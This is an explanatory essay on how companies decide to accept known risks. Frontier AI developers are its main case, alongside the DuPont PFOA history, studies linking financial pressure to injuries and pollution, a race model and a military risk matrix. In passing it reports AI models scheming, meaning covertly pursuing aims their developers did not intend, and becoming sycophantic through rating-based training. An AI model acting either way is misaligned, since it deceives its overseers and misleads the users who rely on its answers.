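# How companies govern risks they know about and choose not to mitigate, with AI developers as the main case

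## What it means to accept a known risk

Risk acceptance is a decision to proceed with a known risk without reducing it further. Companies do this constantly. For example, a chemical plant keeps running with an older type of valve, or a software firm ships a program with known bugs. Often someone inside the company has proposed a mitigation (a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe), and someone with more authority has rejected it because of the cost, the delay or what a competitor might do in the meantime. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have worked out over decades who may make these decisions and on what grounds. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, started much later. Since 2023, several of them have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the safeguards required for each model risk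 and who decides.

### The basic terms

Risk has two standard definitions, and they can lead to different decisions. The International Organization for Standardization's guideline *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect may be good or bad. Safety engineers use the narrower definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability of harm to people with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the stages of its review from ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority on content, because protecting people is the main aim of AI safety.

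Under ISO 31000, an injury to someone with no connection to the company counts only so far as it affects the company's objectives, such as keeping its licence or its reputation. Under Guide 51, the injury counts in itself. ISO's vocabulary of risk terms, in the final draft of *Risk management* (2021), reduces this difference slightly by tying objectives to the needs of "interested parties", a group that includes anyone a decision can affect, but the company still chooses the objectives.

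Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company has taken measures to reduce it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives an example from AI. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that a training technique could cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. The scheming that remains is a residual risk, which the developer may accept. Any such figure is an estimate, since a safeguard may not have the effect its designers assumed.

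The risk owner is the person accountable for a risk and for what the company does about it. ISO's definition requires the owner to have both accountability and authority, but companies often give these to different people. A safety researcher who would be blamed for an incident but cannot delay a launch is not the risk owner under this definition. In safety practice as Feakins and colleagues describe it, the owner chooses between accepting a residual risk and spending more to reduce it.

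Definitions of risk acceptance differ on whether it requires a deliberate choice, which matters a good deal for judging companies. *Risk Acceptance*, a lexicon entry from the International Association of Drilling Contractors, lists several. ISO defines it as an "informed decision to take a particular risk" and notes that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2010 lexicon counted any "explicit or implicit decision" to take no action on a risk, so under that definition a company can accept a risk without anyone having chosen to.

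### Avoid, reduce, transfer, accept

ISO calls anything a company does about a risk "treatment". Risk managers usually sort treatments into four kinds: avoiding the risk, reducing it, transferring it and accepting it. The 2009 edition of ISO 31000 lists seven options, which BCMpedia's *Risk Treatment* reproduces. The UK government gives its departments a very similar list in *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, updated in June 2025.

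Most of the seven options fit the fourfold scheme. Avoiding a risk means stopping the activity or never starting it. Reducing a risk covers removing its source, changing its likelihood and changing its consequences. Transferring a risk means sharing it with another party through a contract or insurance, and accepting it means retaining it by informed decision. The remaining option, taking or increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity, has no obvious place among the four, although it describes fairly well what an AI developer does when it trains a more capable model. The wording may change again, because ISO's *Risk management* page lists a third edition of ISO 31000 in committee draft, which will replace the 2018 text.

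A hypothetical example shows how the treatments differ. A frontier AI developer is about to launch a model, and its safety staff estimate a 5% chance of an incident in the next year that would cause outsiders $10 billion in damage. A monitoring system would cut that chance to 1% and cost $160 million over the same year, mostly in revenue lost by launching later. If the incident happened, the company would pay compensation for 10% of the damage, and outsiders would bear the rest.

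Cancelling the launch would avoid the risk. Buying the monitoring system would reduce it, but the company would still be accepting the remaining 1% chance of an incident. Insurance against the company's own $1 billion share would transfer part of the cost, but people outside the company would face the same 5% chance of the same incident. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues don't count transfer or acceptance as mitigation. If the company launched without the system, it would be accepting the full 5% chance. Whether that is sensible depends on whether the company counts all of the damage or only its own tenth.

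### Four situations that look alike from outside

Suppose the incident happens and causes a large loss, and the company turns out to have had no monitoring system. Four quite different histories could have led to this, though outsiders usually accuse the company of knowing about the risk and doing nothing.

In one possible case, nobody at the company had thought of this kind of incident. In another, an engineer had worked out the 5% estimate and sent it to a manager, who left it out of the summary for the launch meeting, so some staff knew of the risk but nobody who could act on it did. In a third, an executive with authority over the launch read the estimate and the price, and declined the system. In a fourth, the executives all knew of the proposal, but it stayed on the agenda for three months and the launch date arrived before anyone had approved or rejected it.

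Only the executive who read the figures and declined the system accepted the risk in ISO's sense. Leaving the agenda item unsettled might count as an "implicit decision" under the Homeland Security definition, and a company could later describe it as a strategy. That is a good reason to prefer ISO's wording when judging conduct.

The best way to tell the four apart is to look at documents from before the incident, especially risk registers and hazard logs. A risk register lists risks with their priority, their owners and the plans for dealing with them, and a hazard log tracks sources of possible harm and the work on each.

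| Situation | Evidence that points to it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was unknown | Test plans, hazard logs and incident reports with no trace of this kind of harm | An earlier test result, near miss or staff message that describes it |
| Staff knew, but no decider did | Messages or test reports among staff; launch papers that omit the risk | Minutes or briefings which show that a decider had the estimate |
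| A decider weighed the mitigation and declined it | A dated record with the measure, its cost and effect, the reasons and the name of the decider | A record written after the incident, or signed by someone without authority over the launch |
| Deciders knew, but nobody decided | A register entry with no owner or no chosen treatment; an item that moves from one meeting to the next | A recorded choice, however brief |

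None of this evidence is conclusive. A company that tests little will have clean logs, so if it did not know about a risk, we must also ask whether reasonable testing would have found it. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. A missing record does not prove that nobody decided to accept a risk, because executives sometimes decide in conversation. It is stronger evidence if the organisation normally keeps records of the kind the Orange Book describes, which give the reasons for choosing an option and name the people accountable for approving it.

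Real cases can also fail to fit any single row. The executive may have read "low likelihood" where the engineer had written 5%, or may have known about the risk but never heard that a monitoring system was available. In both cases the executive made a decision, but it is doubtful whether it was informed, and an investigator has to establish what was on the page the executive read.

### Why acceptance is often legitimate

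No activity is free of risk. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a playground, where a child may get hurt even if the builder limits the height of a fall, softens the ground and puts up warnings for parents. The paper argues that nobody can fully align autonomous robots with human values if the robots keep learning after their designers have finished with them, so incidents will keep occurring and designers have to ask which ones are acceptable. The Orange Book similarly says that risk is inherent in public services and that an organisation that avoids all risk will not succeed.

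Treating one risk can also create another, as ISO notes. Feakins and colleagues give the example of training models on human ratings of their answers. Developers do this partly to make harmful output rarer, but it can also make a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. A risk owner may reasonably accept some sycophancy in exchange for less harmful output.

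At some point, too, reducing a risk further costs more than it is worth. British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may stop when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues think this principle helps with the most extreme AI risks, where even a negligible chance of an unlimited harm seems to outweigh everything else. It probably helps less than they suggest, because nobody can call a cost disproportionate without first estimating the benefit, and that is hard to do for a catastrophe without precedent.

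### What makes it troubling

Accepting a risk is easiest to defend when the people who decide are the ones who would suffer the harm. In the invented example, outsiders would suffer 90% of the damage. Economists call damage that a company's decision causes to outsiders an externality. Feakins and colleagues write that developers, regulators and users all need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate. Van Lier and colleagues write that applying every available safety measure does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable to society. They want that risk to be limited and justified, and its assessment to stay open to revision.

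Accepting a risk for commercial reasons is not wrong in itself. The Orange Book tells departments to balance the benefits of a treatment against its costs, though it adds that the justification should go beyond economics and include the organisation's obligations and stakeholders' views. A company that saves money by not backing up its own sales records is mainly risking its own property. The same reason looks worse when the company keeps the savings and other people bear most of the risk, as they would if the invented developer launched without its monitoring system.

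Secrecy makes both problems harder to correct. People who do not know that a company has accepted a risk on their behalf cannot object to it or take precautions. Under the Orange Book, the UK government undertakes to be open about how it understands and handles risks to the public. Private companies have made no such general commitment. They sometimes have a fair reason to withhold details, since a full account of what a monitoring system misses would help an attacker, but that hardly justifies hiding that they decided to accept a risk.

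### Who decides, and at what points

ISO 31000 makes top management accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies, such as a board of directors, accountable for overseeing how management does it. In practice, product managers propose the launch and know how a delay would affect the business. Safety staff test the product, estimate the risk and recommend mitigations. An executive, who is usually the risk owner for anything large, makes the decision. Internal audit, which is independent of management, checks whether the risk controls work and reports to the board. The board decides which kinds of risk the company is willing to take and how much of each. Under the Orange Book, it is also expected to make sure that serious problems reach it quickly.

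Companies differ in who decides whether to accept a known risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, compares the frameworks of a dozen AI developers. At NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also builds AI models, a business unit leader approves the risk assessment for models in the second-highest risk class, and an independent committee approves it for models in the highest.

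A frontier AI developer must decide whether to accept known risks at least three times for each model. The first is before training, when it chooses the data and the design, and when some risks are easiest to deal with. Feakins and colleagues mention changing training to limit a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, and the earlier decision whether to build a design whose reasoning humans would find harder to follow. They criticise AI researchers for concentrating on release, by which time developers have already made many of the important choices. Some developers plan for stopping earlier. Under the versions of their frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI would halt further development of a model at its "critical" level until safeguards met a set standard, and Meta would stop development.

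The next decision is whether the company's own staff may use the model. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside has access. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies make this decision than about release decisions, and they cite researchers who suspect there may be few rules for it.

Release is the most visible of the three decisions, and a developer can do it in several ways. The developer can start with a small group of users, keep the model on its own servers so that it can watch for misuse and cut it off, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), which it cannot later take back.

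The frameworks are detailed, but Bengio and colleagues found that, as of February 2026, there was no established mechanism for validating developers' risk acceptance decisions before release. Companies had begun to write down acceptance criteria, which are rules set beforehand on how much risk they may accept, but suitable limits were hard to set, especially for risks with wide effects on society. Few outside assessments had examined whether developers kept to their own frameworks, partly because most frameworks were new and little information was public, and there was no standard external audit. Outsiders therefore had no accepted procedure for checking whether a particular decision was right, though this does not imply that the decisions were wrong. Even policymakers had only limited information about how developers test and monitor their models.

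## Weighing the cost of a mitigation, and when declining it pays

A mitigation can be worthwhile for society as a whole but not for the company that has to pay for it. A company that follows its own interest will decline such a mitigation, even if all its estimates are right.

### How much of the harm the company bears

In the invented example, the monitoring system would cut the chance of a $10 billion incident from 5% to 1%. Expected harm is the chance of an incident multiplied by the damage it would cause, so the system would lower expected harm from $500 million to $100 million. The system would cost $160 million and avert $400 million of expected harm, a net gain of $240 million if we count everyone's losses.

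The system would cost $160 million and avert $400 million in expected harm. The company would pay for only 10% of that harm, so buying the system would save it $40 million in expected losses and leave it $120 million worse off. The break-even share is the cost of a measure divided by the total expected harm it averts, which here is 40%. The company would gain from buying the system if it bore more than that share of the harm. At a 10% share, it would gain only if the system cost less than $40 million.

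Better estimates might not settle the matter. Suppose the system removes four-fifths of the risk, however large it is at first. The system is worth at least $160 million to everyone taken together if the initial chance of an incident is above 2%, but to the company alone only if the chance is above 20%. Between those figures, the company and the public would want different things even if they agreed on the facts. Even if the safety staff persuaded the executives that the chance was 10% instead of 5%, the executives would still have no financial reason to buy the system.

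The 10% share is also uncertain, because a company pays compensation only if someone discovers the harm, traces it to the company, and wins in court or forces a settlement, all of which takes time. We know enough of the figures behind a decision the chemical company DuPont made in the 1980s to see how much these conditions matter.

### DuPont and PFOA

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont made Teflon at a plant in West Virginia using PFOA, a chemical its staff called C-8. The plant released PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and landfills, and the chemical got into local drinking water. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents that emerged in later lawsuits to work out what the company knew and what its options were worth.

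DuPont's staff had found many of the warning signs by 1984. In the early 1960s, its chief toxicologist found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978, its occupational physician noted raised liver enzymes in workers' blood. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that the chemical does not break down in the environment and accumulates in the body. In 1981, its supplier 3M reported that rat fetuses exposed to PFOA had developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled the chemical while pregnant, and two had eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the people living nearby. In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains around the plant and found PFOA in it.

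On 22 May 1984, DuPont executives met at the company's headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware. According to Shapira and Zingales, the heads of nine business units attended, along with the chief toxicologist and other legal and scientific staff. DuPont could stop using PFOA, keep using it and install equipment to reduce the emissions, or keep using it without the equipment.

*C-8 Meeting Summary*, an internal memo by Schmid, recorded a consensus that PFOA posed no health hazard at low levels of long-term exposure. In longer extracts published by the Environmental Working Group (EWG, 2003), a US campaign organisation, the executives agreed that the deciding issue would be "corporate image, and corporate liability". Schmid expected the legal and medical departments to call for total elimination of the emissions, and the product group to reply that the business could not afford it.

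DuPont kept using PFOA and did not install the equipment. By EWG's figures, the plant's releases rose from 37,000 pounds in 1984 to 86,806 in 1999.

It is less clear that anyone rejected the equipment at the meeting itself. Schmid predicted that DuPont would eventually eliminate all its emissions by some method that would not hurt the business financially. The tap water results were only a day old, and Schmid expected better figures within two weeks. Shapira and Zingales, in a 2017 summary of their research, wrote that the business side overruled the legal and medical departments, but the passage EWG quotes is a forecast of what those departments would say. DuPont may partly have drifted, leaving the question open while production grew. Drift is a weaker explanation for the later years. In 1991, company scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives refused, deciding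 to "do the study after we are sued". When 3M announced in the early 2000s that it would stop supplying PFOA, DuPont began making its own.

The problem became public because a family of farmers near the plant sued after their cattle died. Local residents then filed a class action, and as part of the settlement an independent panel of scientists studied the health effects. In 2012 the panel linked PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. By then, 3,500 of the 70,000 people who drank the contaminated water had been diagnosed with one of them.

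### What the options were worth

Executives in 1984 believed that replacing PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million of annual profit at risk. Shapira and Zingales convert this and the other sums into their value in 1984, because money received or owed later is worth less. The future profits came to about $1.1 billion.

The best way to reduce the emissions was an incinerator. It would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in 1984 terms if the running costs continued indefinitely.

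Shapira and Zingales put the harm to other people at $369 million, a deliberately low estimate. They counted only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and only the six diseases on the panel's list. For each year of exposure, they assumed 21 extra cases of kidney cancer, about one of testicular cancer and 140 of thyroid disease, among others. They valued each life lost at $3.6 million in 1984 dollars. They left out environmental damage and the reduced quality of life of people who survived their illness.

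| Option in 1984 | For DuPont's shareholders | For people near the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using PFOA | Loss of profits worth about $1.1 billion | No new emissions |
| Continue with an incinerator | Cost of $18.8 million | Much lower emissions |
| Continue without one | Some chance of penalties worth about $100 million | Harm of at least $369 million |

For society, the incinerator was clearly the best choice. PFOA was already in the water, so the incinerator would not have prevented all of the harm, but preventing even 6% would have made it worth building. The conclusion holds even if doubts about the value placed on a life, or the number of cancers, reduce the $369 million by a large factor.

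Whether preventing a harm pays for shareholders depends on the chance of getting caught. The standard economic rule is that causing harm pays when B > π(L + R), where B is what the company gains by not preventing the harm, π is the probability of detection and punishment, L is the legal penalty, and R is the business it would lose from a damaged reputation. DuPont gained about $19 million by not building the incinerator and later paid legal penalties worth about $100 million in 1984 terms. If we set R to zero, as Shapira and Zingales do at this step, building the incinerator would have saved shareholders money only if the probability of detection and punishment was above 19%. Stopping production never made financial sense for them, because even certain punishment would have cost far less than the $1.1 billion in profits.

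The 19% threshold depends on the assumptions. If DuPont had also expected to lose $100 million from damage to its reputation, the threshold would fall to about 9%. But Shapira and Zingales overstate the incinerator's benefit by assuming it would have avoided the whole legal penalty. According to the extracts in EWG's account, the executives noted that the company was already liable for 32 years of emissions. If DuPont would have owed half of the penalty anyway, the threshold rises to about 38%, and declining the incinerator looks even better for shareholders.

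### What a delay of 33 years does

The penalties added up to more than $1.1 billion, but they were worth far less in 1984 because DuPont paid them so late. Shapira and Zingales discount them at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on US Treasury bills at the time. At that rate, the largest settlement, $670 million in 2017, would have counted for only about $31 million in a decision made 33 years earlier, in 1984.

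Most of the $100 million comes from 2005, when DuPont paid a reported $107 million to settle the class action, agreed to health studies and monitoring valued at around $350 million, and settled with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for $16.5 million. Together these were worth about $66 million in 1984. Shapira and Zingales also write that a $1 billion penalty in 2017 equals $100 million in 1984, but at their own discount rate it equals about $46 million. The error works against their argument, because the correct, smaller penalty would deter less.

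If DuPont had expected to pay the full $1.1 billion at once, the incinerator would have been worth building at any probability of detection above 2%. The delay in payment raised that threshold to 19%. To offset a 33-year delay with a larger fine alone, a court would have to multiply the fine by about 22. This is partly why Shapira and Zingales prefer remedies that bring information out sooner.

### Would DuPont have expected to get away with it?

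Nobody knows what probability the executives had in mind, or whether they thought in probabilities. Shapira and Zingales argue from two kinds of evidence that the probability was almost certainly below 19%.

Enforcement was weak at the time. In 1991, the EPA let chemical companies report risks late without facing the full penalties. The companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Evidently they had withheld a lot of information, and the regulator had mostly not found it.

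Their other evidence is the series of lucky events that led to the penalties. Through a family connection, the farmers found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. The company had been careful about what it put in writing, but its managers and lawyers did not yet realise that the other side could obtain their personal emails on company servers for use in court. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill, which most states did not allow. Finally, the residents' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study with about 65,000 participants instead of dividing it up, as was usual. If each of these four events had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

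The multiplication is less persuasive than the enforcement record, because it gives only the chance that DuPont would get caught in this particular way. A whistleblower might have come forward instead, or a university laboratory might have tested the water. Almost any real event looks improbable if we multiply the probabilities of enough of the steps that led to it. The penalties would probably have been smaller if DuPont had been caught another way, though. 3M had made the same chemical, and litigation against it stalled in Minnesota, where the law did not allow claims for medical monitoring.

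The case is also limited as evidence of deliberate calculation, because Shapira and Zingales find no clear proof that DuPont's leaders consciously decided to harm people. The documents show that there was real uncertainty about how dangerous PFOA was and that important facts stayed in separate parts of the company. Schmid's memo omitted key details about PFOA's effects, so an executive who relied on it would have thought the chemical less harmful than the company's scientists did. This is similar to an executive reading "low likelihood" where the engineer had written 5%. However, the company had already set strict exposure limits for its own workers, and the memo contained no comparable assurance about the people living nearby.

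Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it was an unlikely offender, with a good reputation and the money to reduce its emissions. They do not claim to know how common such decisions are. Their calculation shows that a well-run company could have served its shareholders by declining a cheap and effective mitigation, but not that DuPont declined it for that reason.

### Evidence from many companies

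If companies cut back on safety when doing so pays, injuries and pollution should rise when companies are short of money or under pressure to deliver results, and fall when harm costs them more. Several large studies have looked for these patterns, mostly in employee injuries, which US companies have to record.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared workplace injuries at companies that met stock analysts' profit forecasts, or beat them by no more than two cents a share, with injuries at companies that missed the forecasts or beat them by more. Managers who only just meet a forecast are more likely to have put the business under strain to do so. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a sample of 868 companies and more than 35,000 annual workplace records from 2002 to 2011. It reports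 that the median workplace had 4.24 recorded injuries per 100 employees in companies that just met the forecast, compared with 3.69 in the others. After controlling for other differences, the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher in the companies that just met it.

The increase was smaller where injuries cost the company more: in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised insurance premiums by more, and in companies that depended on government contracts, since a bad safety record can disqualify a bidder. We would expect this if companies respond to the share of the harm they bear themselves.

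In their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel instead suggest that managers chasing a target lose sight of safety, and that higher costs make safety harder to forget. If so, many of these companies never accepted the extra risk in ISO's sense, because nobody made an informed decision. Their data cannot distinguish a manager who forgot about safety from one who gave it up on purpose. Companies that just meet forecasts may also differ from the rest in some way that the controls missed.

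Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, examined whether companies short of money have more injuries, using 43,721 yearly workplace records from 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its injury rate the next year was 5.6% higher. Debt in later years had no such relation to injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

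Because indebted companies may differ in other ways, Cohn and Wardlaw also examined three events that changed some companies' cash and not others':

- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. Injuries fell at companies that had such profits.
- In the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008, companies could not easily renew loans. Injuries rose at companies with a lot of debt about to fall due.
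- When oil prices rose, oil companies had more cash for their other businesses. Injuries fell at their workplaces outside the oil industry.

From these events they estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The estimate from the credit crisis is the weakest because the two groups of companies already differed before it. The oil comparison included only 19 oil companies. The agreement among estimates from three unrelated events is more convincing than any one estimate.

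Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's injury rate went with a 6.1% fall in its value, although poor management might explain both. Companies short of cash may therefore be turning down safety measures that would pay for themselves, because they would have to spend the money now and wait for the benefit. A company's refusal doesn't prove that the measure was a bad investment, even for that company.

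A boom can make a company richer but less careful about safety. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied metal mines in the United States as world metal prices changed. When prices rose, mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules, because an hour spent on safety now cost more in lost output. When a mine's cash increased but the value of its output did not, injuries fell. They conclude that the cost of lost output generally matters more than the extra cash.

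Injured employees can at least claim compensation, and employers may have to pay more for risky jobs. People outside the company usually have neither protection, so studies of pollution are closer to the DuPont case. According to UCLA Anderson Review, *Meet, beat, and pollute* (Thomas, Yao and colleagues, 2022) found that US companies released 15% more toxic substances when they were close to their profit forecasts. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Jing, Keasey and colleagues) found that companies released more toxic pollution after they lost some of the analysts who followed them. The effect was stronger where environmental regulators were less strict, which fits the rule that companies take more care when someone is likely to notice.

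### When a competitor faces the same choice

The example so far has left out competitors. Most of the monitoring system's $160 million cost was revenue lost by launching later, and some of that revenue would go to a competitor.

Suppose a second developer, B, is about to launch a similar model and can buy the same system. The system itself costs $20 million. If only one developer buys it, that developer launches later and loses another $140 million in business to its rival. If both buy it, both launch later and neither loses business to the other. As before, a developer expects to pay $50 million in compensation without the system (5% of $1 billion) and $10 million with it. The table gives each developer's expected gain or loss in millions of dollars.

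| | B buys the system | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys the system** | A: −30, B: −30 | A: −170, B: +90 |
| **A skips it** | A: +90, B: −170 | A: −50, B: −50 |

A does better by skipping the system whatever B does. If B buys it, skipping gains A $90 million instead of losing it $30 million. If B skips it, A loses $50 million instead of $170 million. B's position is the same, so both skip and each loses $50 million. Both would be better off if both bought it, because each would then lose only $30 million. People outside the companies lose far more, because their expected share of the damage from the two models rises from $180 million to $900 million.

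A rule or an enforceable agreement that bound both developers would cut each one's cost from $160 million to $20 million. Each would then want the system if it bore more than 5% of the harm, and each bears 10%. So when an executive reports that a safeguard is too expensive, a useful question is how much of the expense would remain if competitors had to adopt it too. Some developers' safety frameworks address this problem with clauses about what competitors do.

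The table assumes the developers choose once, at the same time, and cannot rely on each other's promises. Companies that face the same choice with every new model might learn to cooperate, provided each could see whether the other had kept its safeguards.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

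A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 it does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, they choose complete safety.

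Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

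More enmity between teams raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The risk falls as μ, the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting, rises. For example, two fully hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities choose complete safety once μ reaches 2. Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because a larger field is more likely to contain a very capable team that can win without taking chances.

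The model's most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. The model does not cover what would happen if teams could check each other's safeguards.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single winner, a single decision and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, whereas real developers release one AI system after another and share the market. The model is useful because it separates the effect of competition from the problem of outsiders bearing the harm. In it, a disaster is as bad for the winning team as any outcome can be, and teams still take large risks. Even a sincere fear of catastrophe is therefore not enough to make a developer careful if it believes a rival would otherwise finish first.

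### How far this applies to AI developers

The delay that protected DuPont would be much shorter for some AI harms. If criminals use a model in a cyberattack, the damage may appear within days, and the executives who declined a safeguard will probably still be in their jobs. By the time the news about PFOA came out, DuPont's leaders from the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the coverage. At the discount rate used for DuPont, a penalty due in two years has a present value of 83% of the full amount. Outsiders can also test a released model, whereas hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of PFOA.

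Other AI harms are more like pollution. Shapira and Zingales conclude that the threat to a company's reputation deters harmful conduct when the harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not when it is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. If sycophantic models slowly made many people's decisions worse, it would be hard to trace any one person's loss to a particular model. It is also hard for outsiders to detect harm from models that a developer uses only internally.

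Fast progress makes safeguards that take time more expensive. Each week of delay costs a frontier developer more when demand for its next model is strong, much as it costs a mine more when metal prices are high. Plentiful investment may ease the shortage of cash that Cohn and Wardlaw studied, but it doesn't reduce the cost of delay.

A company cannot lose more than it has, so its shareholders bear only part of the harm from a large enough disaster. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by four percentage points, and the developer is worth $20 billion. The safeguard averts $4 billion of expected harm, but at most $800 million of that can fall on the developer's shareholders, so they would lose money by paying $1 billion for it. If the disaster were ten times as large, the safeguard would be worth ten times as much to the public but still no more than $800 million to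 shareholders. Executives may also fear such a disaster for their own sake, which would make them more careful than this calculation implies, though DuPont's executives had less reason for that fear.

The small number of frontier developers probably helps. In most versions of the race model, fewer teams means less danger, and a handful of companies can watch each other more easily than a crowded industry can. But the incentive to skip a safeguard remains, since it was already strong in the payoff table with only two companies.

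## Setting in advance which risks may be accepted, and by whom

A company can guard against the temptation to skip safeguards by deciding, long before a launch, how much risk it will accept and who may accept it. Close to a launch, the losses from delay are large and certain, while the harm from skipping safeguards is only possible. An executive who sets the limit a year earlier does not yet know which product it will delay.

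A written limit also makes it easier for a safety researcher to object to a launch. The researcher only has to show that the model exceeds the limit, rather than persuade executives that the risk is too high, and the executives have to explain why they want to break their own rule. When it announced a new safety framework, Anthropic (2026) credited the earlier versions with this effect, saying that staff built better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons because they had to meet a set standard before launch.

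The drawback of setting limits early is that the company knows less then than it will later. Anthropic's first framework required a full round of tests every three months, and the company extended the interval to six months after finding that teams were rushing the tests. Companies therefore need a way to change their limits, and outsiders need a way to judge whether a change is a real correction or just an excuse. They can ask whether the company already knew, when it changed a limit, which launch the old limit would have blocked.

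### A matrix that decides who signs

The US Department of Defense's 2012 standard MIL-STD-882E requires larger risks to be accepted by more senior people. Engineers first assign each hazard in a weapon or vehicle to one of four severity categories. A catastrophic hazard could kill someone, cause permanent total disability, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical hazard could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal hazard could cause someone to miss a day of work or cost at least $100,000, and anything less severe is negligible.

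The engineers then estimate how likely the hazard is to cause harm over the life of the equipment. The two ratings together give the risk level. The percentages below are example values from the standard's appendix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
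| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the department's purchasing rules, a programme's manager may accept low and medium risks. The executive who oversees a group of programmes must sign off on serious risks, and the top purchasing official of a service such as the Navy must sign off on high ones. Each risk must be accepted before anyone is exposed to the hazard. For serious and high risks, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must also formally agree.

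A delay hurts the programme manager most, because the manager has a deadline and a budget. Under the matrix, people with less to lose from a delay make the larger decisions, and those who will face the danger have a say.

In the invented example, a $10 billion incident with a 5% chance of happening counts as catastrophic and probable, so the risk is high and only the most senior official could accept it. The developer could not lower the risk level by counting only its own $1 billion share of the damage, because that also far exceeds $10 million.

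The monitoring system would cut the chance to 1%, which is still "probable", so the risk would remain high. It would be high even at 0.2%. The system would avert $400 million of expected harm without changing the risk level or who has to sign, so a manager who looked only at the level would see no reason to buy it. The matrix determines who decides, but it can't replace a comparison of costs and benefits. The military standard separately requires programmes to reduce risks as far as cost, schedule and performance allow.

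The top category also covers both an incident that costs $10 million and one that costs $10 billion. An AI developer that copied the matrix would need to add columns, perhaps for risks that only the board could accept and risks that nobody could.

A team can also get a risk rated at a lower level by splitting it into parts. Suppose ten separate faults could each cause a catastrophe with a probability of 0.09%. That probability counts as "remote", so each fault is rated a serious risk. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 0.9%, which is rated a high risk. If the team lists the faults separately, the most senior official never sees any of them.

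### What the European Union's code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies acceptance criteria to AI. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

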